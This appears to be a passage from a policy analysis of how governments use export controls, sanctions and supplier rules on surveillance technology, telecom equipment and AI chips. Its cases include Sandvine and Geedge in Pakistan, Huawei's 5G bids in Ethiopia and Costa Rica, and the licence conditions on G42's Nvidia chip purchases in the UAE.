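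Pakistan is unusual among these customers. The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology their governments had not had before. So Geedge was already finding buyers without a Western company having to leave first. In a 2024 speech, Fang said the company was expanding abroad and "promoting Chinese solutions and technologies globally", and he linked this to the Belt and Road Initiative.

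### The United States puts Sandvine on a sanctions list

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department added Sandvine to its Entity List. Anyone supplying the company with goods or technology covered by American export rules now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The only reason given in the Federal Register (2024) notice was that Sandvine had supplied technology that Egypt's government used to monitor the web on a mass scale, block news and target political actors and human rights activists.

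The United States used a tool designed for national security to enforce a rights norm against a company from an allied country. The case concerned Egypt, whose government the United States had shielded from IMF conditions in the 1990s. The penalty was presumably easier to impose because it fell on Egypt's supplier rather than on Egypt.

The listing can't explain why Sandvine gave up its business in Pakistan, because the company left in 2023, before it was listed, and the notice doesn't mention Pakistan. Sandvine may have expected trouble, but what happened in Pakistan is evidence about the effects of a supplier's withdrawal rather than of the sanction.

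The listing changed Sandvine quickly. In September 2024 the company, now AppLogic Networks, announced new owners and said it would leave every country the Economist Intelligence Unit's index classed as non-democratic. It had already left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more. It also admitted that governments had misused its products and that its earlier responses had been insufficient. The Commerce Department took it off the list that October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List* (2024) quotes a State Department official as saying that tools like the list "work in driving reform".

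The digital rights group Access Now was more guarded in *Proceed with caution* (2024). It agreed that targeted sanctions had influenced the company, but said it was not yet clear whether the company's commitments would lead to lasting improvement.

American pressure has had less effect on the Chinese side of this trade. Amnesty notes that the first Trump administration sanctioned CEIEC, which had exported similar technology to Venezuela. CEIEC is a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, and another subsidiary, ELINC China, later shipped servers for Pakistan's new filter. Sandvine had far more to lose because it had an American owner when it was listed and customers in democracies.

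### What remained in Egypt

Sandvine promised to stop serving Egypt's government by the end of March 2025 and other customers there by the end of that year. In January 2026 AppLogic Networks announced that Sandvine had left the last of the more than 20 countries it was exiting.

The following month, a group of human rights organisations and independent news outlets asked the company for proof. In their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom facilitated by AppLogic* (2026), they said Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites. They asked whether any Sandvine equipment remained there and how the company was making it unusable.

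AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine did business in Egypt or owned any hardware there. Sandvine machines could still be running in Egypt, though, because customers own the machines they buy and may keep using them. In Pakistan, the supplier that replaced Sandvine kept using its machines. The continued blocking in Egypt doesn't prove that the same happened there, since Egypt could be using other companies' equipment.

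Sandvine also lost what control it had when it left. While winding down its business, the company said it would keep its contractual authority to act when customers broke their licence terms, but after the exit it had no contract to enforce. By its own account, the legal and technical steps it had taken against misuse while it was still selling had not been enough, so staying would have protected people only if the company had been much stricter.

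AppLogic Networks describes itself as the only networking vendor in the world that has chosen to do business in democracies. If that is true, the governments it left can still buy from all the others. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sandvine to withdraw from 56 countries following U.S. sanctions over surveillance* (2024) points out that Sandvine named only Egypt among the 56 countries, so it is hard to check how many have bought from another vendor.

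### Whether joint controls would have worked

Geedge's filter in Pakistan depended on software from Thales, a French company. The software manages Geedge's licences, which control who may run its products, and Amnesty International says Geedge's machines won't run without it. Thales had not answered Amnesty's questions when the findings came out. A French ban on such sales could have interrupted Geedge's business and might have delayed the project by some months, but a company able to build a national filter could probably write its own licensing software.

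The American component would have been harder to stop. Niagara Networks, a Silicon Valley company, had supplied hardware for the first filter, and Geedge reused it in the second. An export control in 2023 would have come too late to keep that hardware out of Pakistan. Niagara told Amnesty that "oftentimes we do not know the end customers", which is plausible for a company that sells general networking equipment through intermediaries. Controls on such equipment would therefore work only if sellers were required to identify the end customers.

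The core software and the servers came from China, so Western governments acting together could have made the new filter slower and more expensive to build, but probably couldn't have prevented it without China's cooperation. The Soviet Union joined the nuclear suppliers because it also feared the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas China has no obvious reason to fear that Pakistan will censor its internet.

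Joint controls look more promising for the interception system, because its main suppliers were based in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan might have turned to a Chinese company for that system too, but there is no sign that either government tested this by refusing a sale. Germany's export control office acknowledged Amnesty's letter without answering its questions, and the German government refused to tell parliament about any export licences. Utimaco and Datafusion had answered Amnesty's earlier questions but did not respond to its findings.

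Placing conditions on sales might have been more useful than banning them. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub, Utimaco's product included compliance features, such as a way to file warrants, but the Pakistani authorities never used them. The Hub says Utimaco should arguably have checked whether customers used these features and required Datafusion to monitor what happened after the sale. Shipments continued for ten years, so the suppliers could have asked repeatedly for evidence of warrants before sending more equipment.

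## Huawei, its rivals and the security rules for telecom networks

Pakistan's interception system works through the country's telecom companies. Governments elsewhere have argued much more about who makes the network than about that kind of access. Since about 2018, the United States has urged other countries to keep Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks because the company is Chinese.

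Few governments in the Global South agreed to a full ban. Some restricted Huawei in part of the network, but rules about who makes the equipment don't limit what a country's own police and spies can do with it.

The dispute also matters for AI because most people reach AI models through a network. *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen, 2024), a memo on an Atlantic Council workshop, reports that participants worried Chinese companies could use their existing networks to push countries towards Chinese AI applications.

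### What a government buys in a mobile network

A mobile network has three main parts. The radio access network is the antennas and base stations that communicate with phones. The core is the computers that identify subscribers and direct their calls and data, and the transport network connects the two. In many countries private operators buy this equipment, so the government influences the choice of supplier through licences and security rules. In Costa Rica, a state company, the Instituto Costarricense de Electricidad (ICE), is a large buyer.

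The equipment stays in use for years and affects the next purchase. Early 5G networks usually ran on top of an operator's 4G network, so it was simplest to buy the new radios from the company that had supplied the old ones. Ulibarri's newspaper column *El ICE, atrapado por Huawei* describes how ICE became dependent on Huawei. In 2009, Huawei won a tender to lease ICE a 3G system. ICE later fined the company for alleged breaches of contract, but Huawei paid in equipment, which deepened the dependence. Contracts for 4G followed, and Huawei does not guarantee that its products will work with other manufacturers' products.

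Open RAN, a set of standards that lets operators combine radio equipment from different makers, could loosen this hold. ICE chose Open RAN for its latest 5G tender, according to TeleInfoToday's *Costa Rica advances 5G deployment with tender evaluation*.

Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly charge 30 to 40 percent less for telecom and computing services than their European and American competitors, according to the Atlantic Council. Chinese state banks lent buyers much of the money they spent. Between 2006 and 2020, China committed an average of $4 billion a year in new finance for such projects. The commitments have since tapered off, and some analysts think Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, are gaining ground. Huawei has succeeded partly because of subsidies, but also because it adapts its products to local needs and can supply a whole system under one contract.

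A ban on Huawei costs the buyer roughly the difference between Huawei's price and a rival's. If a European company charged $100 million for a network and Huawei charged $70 million, a ban would cost the buyer about $30 million, before counting differences in quality or loan terms. A foreign government that wanted the ban would need subsidies or threats worth about that much to persuade the buyer.

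### The American case against Huawei

American officials warned that Huawei could copy traffic passing through its equipment and give it to Chinese intelligence, or disable a network during a conflict. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. Huawei denied that it had spied for China or would do so.

Warnings about Huawei went further than the public evidence. In 2020 American officials said that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the interfaces built for police wiretaps, but they published no technical proof. British engineers had examined Huawei's software for years at a dedicated centre. In 2019 they reported serious defects in how the company developed it, but they did not think the Chinese state had caused those defects.

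Equipment that passes an inspection may become unsafe later, because its manufacturer keeps sending software updates and often helps to maintain the network. The American argument against Huawei therefore doesn't depend on finding a backdoor. But by the same reasoning, buyers have grounds to distrust any manufacturer whose government might want their data. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's own systems, partly to spy on the company's customers.

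A government can respond to these risks in several ways. It can ban manufacturers from certain countries, which is what the United States mostly wanted. It can require every manufacturer's equipment to pass security tests, which might catch the defects the British engineers found but not a hostile update. Or it can restrict who may read the traffic, for example by requiring warrants and keeping a record of every interception. Only this last response protects people from their own government, because without such restrictions an Ericsson network is about as useful to a secret police force as a Huawei one.

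In 2020 the US State Department combined its requests in the Clean Network, a programme that asked governments and companies to keep Chinese suppliers it considered untrustworthy out of their mobile networks, cloud services, undersea cables and app stores. The programme promoted a supplier-security norm, although the State Department also presented it as a way to protect citizens' privacy.

No American company could supply a complete mobile network, so the main alternatives to Huawei were Ericsson, Nokia and South Korea's Samsung. The United States instead offered financing and applied pressure. Its sanctions also made Huawei a riskier supplier by limiting the company's access to advanced chips. Britain reviewed the effect of the sanctions and in 2020 banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment. In the bargaining model, such sanctions lower the value of the rival's offer to every buyer, so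 the United States doesn't have to compensate each one.

### Ethiopia's second mobile operator

In May 2021, Ethiopia awarded its first competitively tendered telecom licence to a consortium that included Kenya's Safaricom, Britain's Vodafone, South Africa's Vodacom, Japan's Sumitomo and CDC Group, a British state investor. The consortium paid $850 million, according to IFC (2022), the World Bank's private-sector arm, which advised the government on the sale. The South African operator MTN and China's Silk Road Fund made the losing bid of $600 million, according to TechCentral.

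The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a state lender, had agreed to lend the winners up to $500 million. It said the project would improve connectivity through "trusted technology", according to Developing Telecoms' *US bets $500M on Vodafone consortium in Ethiopia*. In American policy, that term usually meant equipment from companies other than Huawei and ZTE, the other large Chinese manufacturer. The term expressed trust in the manufacturer and set no technical standard.

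The preference for non-Chinese equipment did not last. In November 2021 an adviser at Ethiopia's finance ministry said the consortium had just signed a deal with Huawei to build network infrastructure, according to TechCentral's *Ethiopia expects Safaricom consortium to start operations soon* (2021). Capacity's *Safaricom picks Huawei and Nokia for Ethiopia network* notes that the British government owned all of CDC Group and had forbidden operators at home to order more Huawei equipment for 5G. Through CDC, it part-owned the consortium that bought from Huawei in Ethiopia.

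By the time of the award, the United States had weakened its own position by pausing DFC's investments in Ethiopia as part of sanctions intended to end the violence in the Tigray region. The sanctions served a human rights norm, but they put in doubt the loan that was supposed to influence the choice of equipment. The pause may not have decided that choice, because Safaricom had said in March 2021 that it would use Huawei and Nokia for 5G in Kenya too.

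The loan was also a weak incentive. The consortium planned to invest $8.5 billion over ten years, including the licence fee, so it could have spent American money on Nokia equipment and other money on Huawei's. If DFC withdrew, the companies expected to borrow elsewhere at a higher cost, so the loan was worth only the difference in borrowing costs. To illustrate, a rate two percentage points lower would save at most $10 million a year on $500 million, while a 30 percent discount on equipment priced at $500 million would save $150 million immediately.

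The winners offered $250 million more than the Chinese-backed bid, which is enough to explain Ethiopia's decision. The result is therefore poor evidence that American finance beat Chinese finance, though the prospect of a cheap loan may have helped the winners to bid that much. A ban on Huawei would not have protected Ethiopians from surveillance by other means, such as Geedge's internet filters.

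### Costa Rica's treaty test

Costa Rica went further than most developing countries in restricting who could supply its 5G networks. In August 2023, President Rodrigo Chaves issued a decree that allowed only companies from countries in the Budapest Convention to supply them. The convention is a treaty under which more than 60 countries harmonise their laws on cybercrime and help each other investigate it. Chaves called membership "the clearest standard", according to *Costa Rica Excludes China from 5G Tech Bidders* in The Tico Times. The decree excluded Huawei because China had not signed the convention.

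Chaves defended the rule by citing an attack by the Russian hacking group Conti, which had disabled the treasury's payment systems. Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica's 5G Network to Exclude China and Russia* reports that he said Costa Rica could not have prosecuted the hackers in Russia because Russia was outside the convention. That is a good reason to want more countries in the convention, but a base station can be secure or insecure whether or not its maker's home country has joined.

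The decree was written in general terms, but Ulibarri, who supports it, says it was specifically meant to exclude Huawei. He cites security and the concerns of American high-tech investors. Chaves issued it around the time of a visit to Washington, according to Centroamérica360's *China presiona a Costa Rica para incluir a sus empresas en la*. The timing suggests American influence but doesn't prove that anyone demanded the rule. China also applied pressure, through an embassy warning that the decree might breach the two countries' free-trade and investment agreements.

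Huawei challenged its exclusion in Costa Rica's constitutional court and lost. Centroamérica360's *Fallo judicial respalda reglamento de ciberseguridad para el 5G en Costa Rica* reports the government's view that the ruling confirmed the state's power to set such rules and found no discrimination. The passages quoted in Centroamérica360's *Sala de lo Constitucional de Costa Rica rechaza recurso de empresa china* are more limited. The judges said it was not their job to decide whether ICE had indirectly kept companies out with technically unjustified requirements, and they sent such complaints to the ordinary courts. Huawei lost there too, according to USAGM, the US government's broadcasting agency, which reported that a court rejected the company's suit against the telecommunications ministry on grounds of national security and public interest.

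ICE's workers had more success. At their request, a court suspended the decree and any award of a 5G contract, as RCR Wireless' *Costa Rican court suspends exclusion of Huawei as a 5G provider* reports. Seven months later, the judge had still not made a final decision on the request. In May 2025, ICE abandoned its first 5G tender, worth $125 million.

Huawei entered the next tender along with Samsung and Nokia, but Ericsson won the radio network and core for $98 million. Murillo (2026) reports in *Contraloría resuelve recursos de licitación 5G del ICE, mantiene adjudicación a Ericsson* that the comptroller general, who reviews public contracts, rejected appeals from Samsung and Nokia in July 2026. None of the appeals the comptroller decided came from Huawei. The comptroller also cancelled the award for the transport network because of a fault in the winning bid's price. León (2026) reports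 in *Contraloría rechaza apelación contra adjudicación de partidas para red 5G del ICE* that ICE then chose another company and that the comptroller rejected an appeal against that choice too.

The American preference therefore prevailed in ICE's 5G network, almost three years after the decree. It is less certain whether the decree kept Huawei out, since the company was able to bid and may have lost on other grounds. The cost of the rule is also unclear. Convergencia Latina's *ICE declares 5G infrastructure bidding process null and void* (2025) says the treaty requirement significantly raised the price of the network. Ericsson's contract was cheaper than the first tender, but the two may not have covered the same work.

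Outside 5G, Huawei's position has hardly changed. In November 2026, ICE was about to buy Huawei terminals that connect homes and offices to its fibre network, according to La Nación's *Se avecina otra millonaria contratación a dedo*. ICE had invited only one bidder, a consortium of two Huawei suppliers, and expected to pay $7.45 million in the first year. A Costa Rican household could soon use an Ericsson mobile network and send its home internet traffic through a Huawei terminal. If the danger is that China might read that traffic, the decree has blocked only one of several ways to do so.

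### Partial bans and the position in 2026

Costa Rica was for some time the only Latin American country to exclude Chinese companies from 5G. Universidad de Navarra's *Las subastas de 5G en Latinaomérica no vetan a Huawei como pedía* argues that politically and economically unstable countries find it harder to refuse Huawei than stronger ones. It also points out that Chinese companies equip most of the region's 3G and 4G networks, so Chinese equipment could already be used for spying without 5G.

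The United States wanted Huawei excluded from Brazil's 5G altogether, but Brazil compromised. The rules of its 2021 auction let commercial operators keep buying from Huawei and required the winners to help pay for a separate, secure network for the federal government, with supplier requirements that Huawei was unlikely to meet. The rules therefore applied the American norm only to official communications.

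The bargaining model helps to explain this outcome. A government network is a small part of a country's telecom system, so choosing a more expensive supplier for it adds little cost. The state also gets most of the benefit, because it protects its own secrets. Ordinary subscribers stay on the commercial networks, where the security of the equipment depends on the operator.

Paraguay was stricter in 2026. *Segunda licitación 5G en Paraguay* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that its regulator kept a technical condition that excludes Chinese technology from a 5G tender. Paraguay has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of China, so China has less that it could withdraw or threaten to withdraw.

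The United States has also found a buyer more likely to accept its terms. In September 2026 Africell, an American-owned operator, confirmed a $99.6 million loan from the US Export-Import Bank for its network in Angola. Tanner reports in *Africell confirms US$99.6m ExIm loan to buy US gear for Angola network* that the loan is mainly meant to let the company buy only American and European equipment. Reuters reported that the Trump administration intended the loan to keep out Huawei and ZTE. Chinese banks have long tied loans to purchases from Chinese firms in much the same way, so competition here seems to be spreading a lending practice rather than a security standard.

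Europe's disagreements make the American request harder to justify elsewhere. In September 2026 the European Parliament backed giving companies two years to remove Chinese suppliers, as El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo para que las* (2026) reports. The European Commission had proposed three years, and Spain wanted four. Germany and Spain are the EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers. Germany has cleared the way to expel Huawei, while Spain has decided to keep it in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026). In November, Spain asked the EU to protect public contracts with Huawei in case the new EU law bans Chinese suppliers, as El Español's *El Gobierno de Sánchez exige a la UE un blindaje para contratos* (2026) reports.

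An EU ban on Huawei could affect poorer buyers in opposite ways. Ericsson and Nokia would sell more in Europe and might be able to charge less abroad. But Huawei would depend more on customers in the Global South and would have reason to cut its prices there, which would make it more expensive for those countries to ban Huawei themselves.

European lenders also have money to bargain with. In December 2026 Vodafone obtained €433 million from the European Investment Bank and the European Commission for mobile and fibre networks in five African countries, according to Pham's *Vodafone secures €433m EU-backed package to expand African networks*. Vodafone belonged to the consortium that bought from Huawei in Ethiopia, so a lender concerned about who made the equipment could not assume that a European borrower would avoid Chinese suppliers.

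### Testing the equipment instead of banning the maker

A rule about quality might have prevented the problems at Papua New Guinea's national data centre, which Huawei built with a loan from a Chinese state bank. A security review paid for by Australia, and reported in the news in 2020, found outdated encryption and poorly configured firewalls. Intruders could reportedly have entered undetected. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

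Australia had already banned Huawei from its own 5G networks, so it had an interest in the result. But other engineers could check findings about encryption and firewalls, which they couldn't do with a secret intelligence assessment. The faults would have exposed the government's files to any competent hacker, but they don't show that Huawei meant to give China access.

If Huawei met the customer's requirements, Papua New Guinea had asked for too little. The review came after the centre was finished and the government had spent the loan. A rival power helped to reveal that a quality norm was missing, but too late to make it a condition of the sale. A buyer could do better by holding back part of the payment until an independent engineer has tested the installation.

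The mobile industry has a testing scheme that applies to every manufacturer, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, developed it with 3GPP, which writes technical standards for mobile networks. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops its software and deals with flaws. Accredited laboratories then test individual products against published security requirements. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia have all put equipment through the scheme.

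Competition may help such a scheme to spread. A manufacturer that foreign governments distrust has a strong reason to seek a certificate, and once it has one, rivals without one risk losing orders. Buyers also want the assurance. A small country without its own laboratory can use the results, which it could not do with a classified warning from an ally.

A certificate alone would not have solved Papua New Guinea's problem, because the laboratory tests a product and not how engineers install it. Testing today's software also cannot rule out a malicious update next year. Governments that fear Chinese control of Huawei therefore have a reason to want more than certification, though certification would protect better against ordinary hackers than a ban based on a supplier's nationality.

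### Do Chinese data rules follow Chinese equipment?

*The Beijing Effect*, by the legal scholars Erie and Streinz, makes the strongest claim about how Chinese networks affect local law. It argues that China's influence depends both on Chinese companies supplying infrastructure and on governments wanting it, so China is not simply exporting a ready-made authoritarian system. These governments also imitate China's approach to data because they hope to gain "data sovereignty", meaning state control over data within the country and across its borders.

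The name "Beijing effect" contrasts with the Brussels effect, which starts from European law. Erie and Streinz say that China influences other countries' data rules by building and operating the systems that carry data, rather than directly through legal instruments, as the EU and the United States have done.

They also argue that most developing countries will not get the sovereignty they want. A government can pass a law that keeps data in the country, but it doesn't fully control the data if a foreign company runs the cables and servers. Chinese companies answer to the Chinese Communist Party to varying degrees, so China may still be able to exert pressure through a system that is closed to other outsiders.

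Erie and Streinz studied laws, regulations and industry reports in Chinese and English, and interviewed people in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. The interviews are valuable because governments rarely publish the agreements behind Chinese digital projects. Erie and Streinz also cite a 2020 survey covering 23 countries, in which 80 percent of respondents in emerging economies trusted Chinese companies, compared with 51 percent in developed ones. Demand for Chinese companies is therefore credible, but people can trust a company without wanting its government's data laws.

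Evidence from one country can show how Chinese equipment might influence laws, but not that it caused the legal changes. Pakistan is a close partner of China and might have copied Chinese policies even if it had bought its networks from Nokia. A better test would compare countries with similar politics but different suppliers, and check whether data laws changed after the equipment arrived.

Pakistan's purchases from Canadian, German and Emirati companies are better evidence of demand from buyers than of promotion by suppliers, because the authorities evidently wanted control over communications and were willing to buy it from several countries. But Geedge manages its systems remotely from China, which supports the warning about sovereignty.

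Costa Rica is a difficult case for any strong version of the theory. Its state operator had depended on Huawei since 2009, yet the government used a treaty drawn up in Europe to exclude Chinese companies from 5G. Erie and Streinz can answer that a country's ability to resist Chinese influence depends partly on its legal and political institutions, and Costa Rica has active courts and a comptroller who cancels faulty contract awards. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure the strength of those institutions beforehand, they can use it to explain any country's choice, whether or not that country copies China.

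## American AI chips for the Gulf and the conditions attached

The United States had no complete mobile network to sell in place of Huawei's, but it faced almost no competition in advanced AI chips. Under the bargaining model, such a supplier can impose demanding conditions, and the Emirati company G42 did accept several. It gave up Chinese equipment, agreed to screen its customers and offered American officials a view into its data centres. But these conditions mainly protected the United States, which in July 2026 dropped the licence requirement through which it had imposed many of them on G42.

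### Why chip licences give leverage

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for AI chips and can set conditions on who uses them. The rules also apply if the buyer resells the chips or transfers them within its own country.

A chip supplier keeps its leverage for longer than a seller of reactors or cameras. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) points out that new chips soon outperform old ones, so a buyer that wants to stay competitive has to keep ordering. Before approving each order, officials can check whether the buyer kept its earlier promises and refuse if it didn't, much as the IMF can withhold the next instalment of a loan. But the chips already installed would keep working after a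 refusal, and the threat would weaken if a rival's chips became as good.

In late 2023 the Biden administration tightened controls on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fearing that the chips could reach China through local companies with Chinese partners. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that the controls halted or delayed major projects, and that Chinese companies then offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. These offers gave Gulf policymakers an alternative, but they preferred American technology and apparently did not value the alternative highly.

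### What G42 gave up before Microsoft invested

G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology companies and selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Microsoft invested in April 2024 and took a seat on the board.

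*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study of four Gulf deals, describes G42's removal of Huawei equipment as the company's own decision, made partly in anticipation of the Microsoft deal. No contract required it. A list of formal conditions would therefore leave out what was probably G42's largest concession, which it made because it knew what American officials wanted.

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement behind the investment is a contract between Microsoft and G42, and the two governments were only consulted on it. The text is secret, but Microsoft says it holds both companies to American standards or better in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Chavez, citing press reports, adds that G42 must exclude Chinese customers and that a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter.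 A breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

The agreement seems to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. Microsoft is also an awkward enforcer because it part-owns G42.

Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration.

### The Diffusion Rule

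On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide system for chip exports. Mince (2025), in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, outlines its main parts: a licence requirement for advanced chips everywhere, new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and an updated scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, the rule divided countries into those that could buy without limit, those that faced a cap, and those that could buy nothing. The UAE was in the capped tier.

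Companies could get better access to American AI chips by meeting security standards. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company based in a close ally could place up to 7 percent of its global AI computing capacity in countries around the world if it met high standards of security and trust. Companies based in most other countries could seek approval by meeting the same security requirements. The terms were public, so an operator in Riyadh or Nairobi could have learned the requirements without first negotiating with the US government.

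The Trump administration announced on 12 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts. President Trump then toured the Gulf and announced a series of chip deals. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS said it would enforce the requirement only for certain groups of countries.

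UAE companies still needed licences, because the UAE was in one of the groups for which BIS continued to enforce that requirement, but they were not subject to the cap. According to the Senate Democrats' report, the UAE could now receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before.

### Two campuses, and licences that came later

The largest project announced on the tour was a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which G42 is to build and fund. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other companies are working with G42 on the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

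Saudi Arabia made its deals through Humain, a new AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Amazon agreed to invest with Humain in a cluster of data centres, where Amazon would run the cloud services. Nvidia agreed to supply an initial 18,000 chips for separate data centres that Humain would run itself.

The governments announced these volumes before settling the safeguards. In October 2025 Chavez found no published security agreement for either Saudi deal. Stargate UAE came under a general partnership between the US and UAE governments, but it had no agreement as specific as the contract between Microsoft and G42.

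American officials held back chips from G42 at first. The first Nvidia licence after the May agreement covered only American companies with data centres in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 responded by advertising its "gold-standard" protections against diversion to China, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department didn't publish.

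G42 wrote its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which the Commerce Department approved, according to Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*. In February 2026 a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American policymakers check whether anyone was using its computers in breach of export rules. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* treats this as a concession already made. But in April the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" such a system, in a statement reported by Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

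### The licences fall away

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries with much easier access to American technology. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the group includes NATO members and other allies, and that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes. BIS did not move Saudi Arabia into the group.

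The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Other companies there can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but each application had been a chance for the US government to set or tighten conditions.

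Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that the rule removed the earlier safeguards along with the licences. The licences had limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE. Remote access matters because a company can train a model on chips it rents over the internet. Chris McGuire, who led the Biden White House's policy on chip exports, called the UAE "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

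American rules against particular uses and users still apply to approved buyers, as the law firm Steptoe stresses in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. A company with its headquarters in China also needs a licence to receive advanced chips, even if the data centre is in the UAE, according to a summary on Mondaq of BIS guidance. That makes it harder for a Chinese company to buy chips there, but not necessarily to rent them. Microsoft's contract with G42 doesn't depend on G42 needing a licence, so the contract presumably still applies, within its narrow scope.

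G42's approval also expires on 6 April 2027. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. American ownership would go further than any earlier condition. It would give the US government more oversight of the company, but would not by itself give Emiratis any new protection from the company or their own government.

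### Sorting the conditions

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from company statements, officials' remarks and press reports. The Diffusion Rule and the July 2026 rule are public, while the Microsoft contract and the detailed licence conditions are not.

| Condition | Kind of norm | Where it applied | How outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and cyber security of data centres | Mainly supplier-security | Microsoft–G42 contract; licences to G42 and Humain | Microsoft and the Commerce Department name the subject but not the terms |
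| No diversion of chips to China | Supplier-security | Export rules, Microsoft–G42 contract, licences | Export rules are public; contract and licence terms known from reporting |
| Screening of customers | Supplier-security | Microsoft–G42 contract | Microsoft names the subject; details from reporting |
| Logs, audits and American inspections | Supplier-security | Expected in Gulf licences in 2025 | Reporting only |
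| Data protection | Rights | Microsoft–G42 contract | Microsoft names the subject only |
| "Responsible AI" | Possibly model-safety | Microsoft–G42 contract | Microsoft names the subject only |
| Limits on police surveillance; labour standards | Rights | None disclosed | Absent from Chavez's account and the July 2026 rule |
| Testing of models before use | Model-safety | None disclosed | Absent from Chavez's account and the July 2026 rule |

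The two entries that might protect the public, data protection and responsible AI, are also the vaguest. Data protection could mean that G42 must keep hackers out of Microsoft's cloud, or that it must refuse improper requests from the Emirati police. The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights don't provide this protection either. They were meant to limit who could obtain powerful models, and a securely stored model can still be unsafe to use.

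The known conditions focus on China, though American officials also had reason to ask about surveillance. The New York Times, cited in CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42*, described G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and other executives as associated with DarkMatter, an Emirati hacking firm that employed former spies. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf governments could use advanced AI for surveillance or repression.

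The July rule even loosened a control meant partly to protect human rights. It lets Emirati government agencies receive some items in the "crime control" category, which includes police equipment, without individual licences. The United States restricts that category partly to keep such items from governments that would abuse them. The exemption has its own terms and may exclude the worst items.

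Chavez is more hopeful and thinks the deals could spread democratic values, even though neither country is a democracy, if they built transparency and accountability into the infrastructure. Chavez wants the United States to consider how buyers intend to use the chips, so that it could refuse to supply them for mass surveillance. But Chavez warns that American companies may compromise on human rights to keep access to Gulf money.

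### Did rivalry weaken the terms?

Supporters of the deals see them as a way to spread good security practice. The Middle East Institute calls the November 2025 approvals a blueprint that the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could follow. G42's behaviour gives this some support. It built a compliance system that it would hardly have needed without American chips, and when Washington left it out of the first licence, it promised more security to try to win the next one. Suppliers were competing for customers, but chips were scarce enough that buyers also had to compete for the supplier's approval.

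The security requirements are secret, however, which makes them hard to copy. The Middle East Institute urged the Commerce Department to publish them so that other companies could plan to comply. The Diffusion Rule would have set a public standard. Private terms for favoured companies replaced it, and G42's licence terms lasted about eight months.

G42 may keep its system anyway, since the company has already paid for it and must satisfy American officials again by April 2027. If G42 kept turning away Chinese customers when no licence required it to, that would be good evidence that it had adopted the norm in practice.

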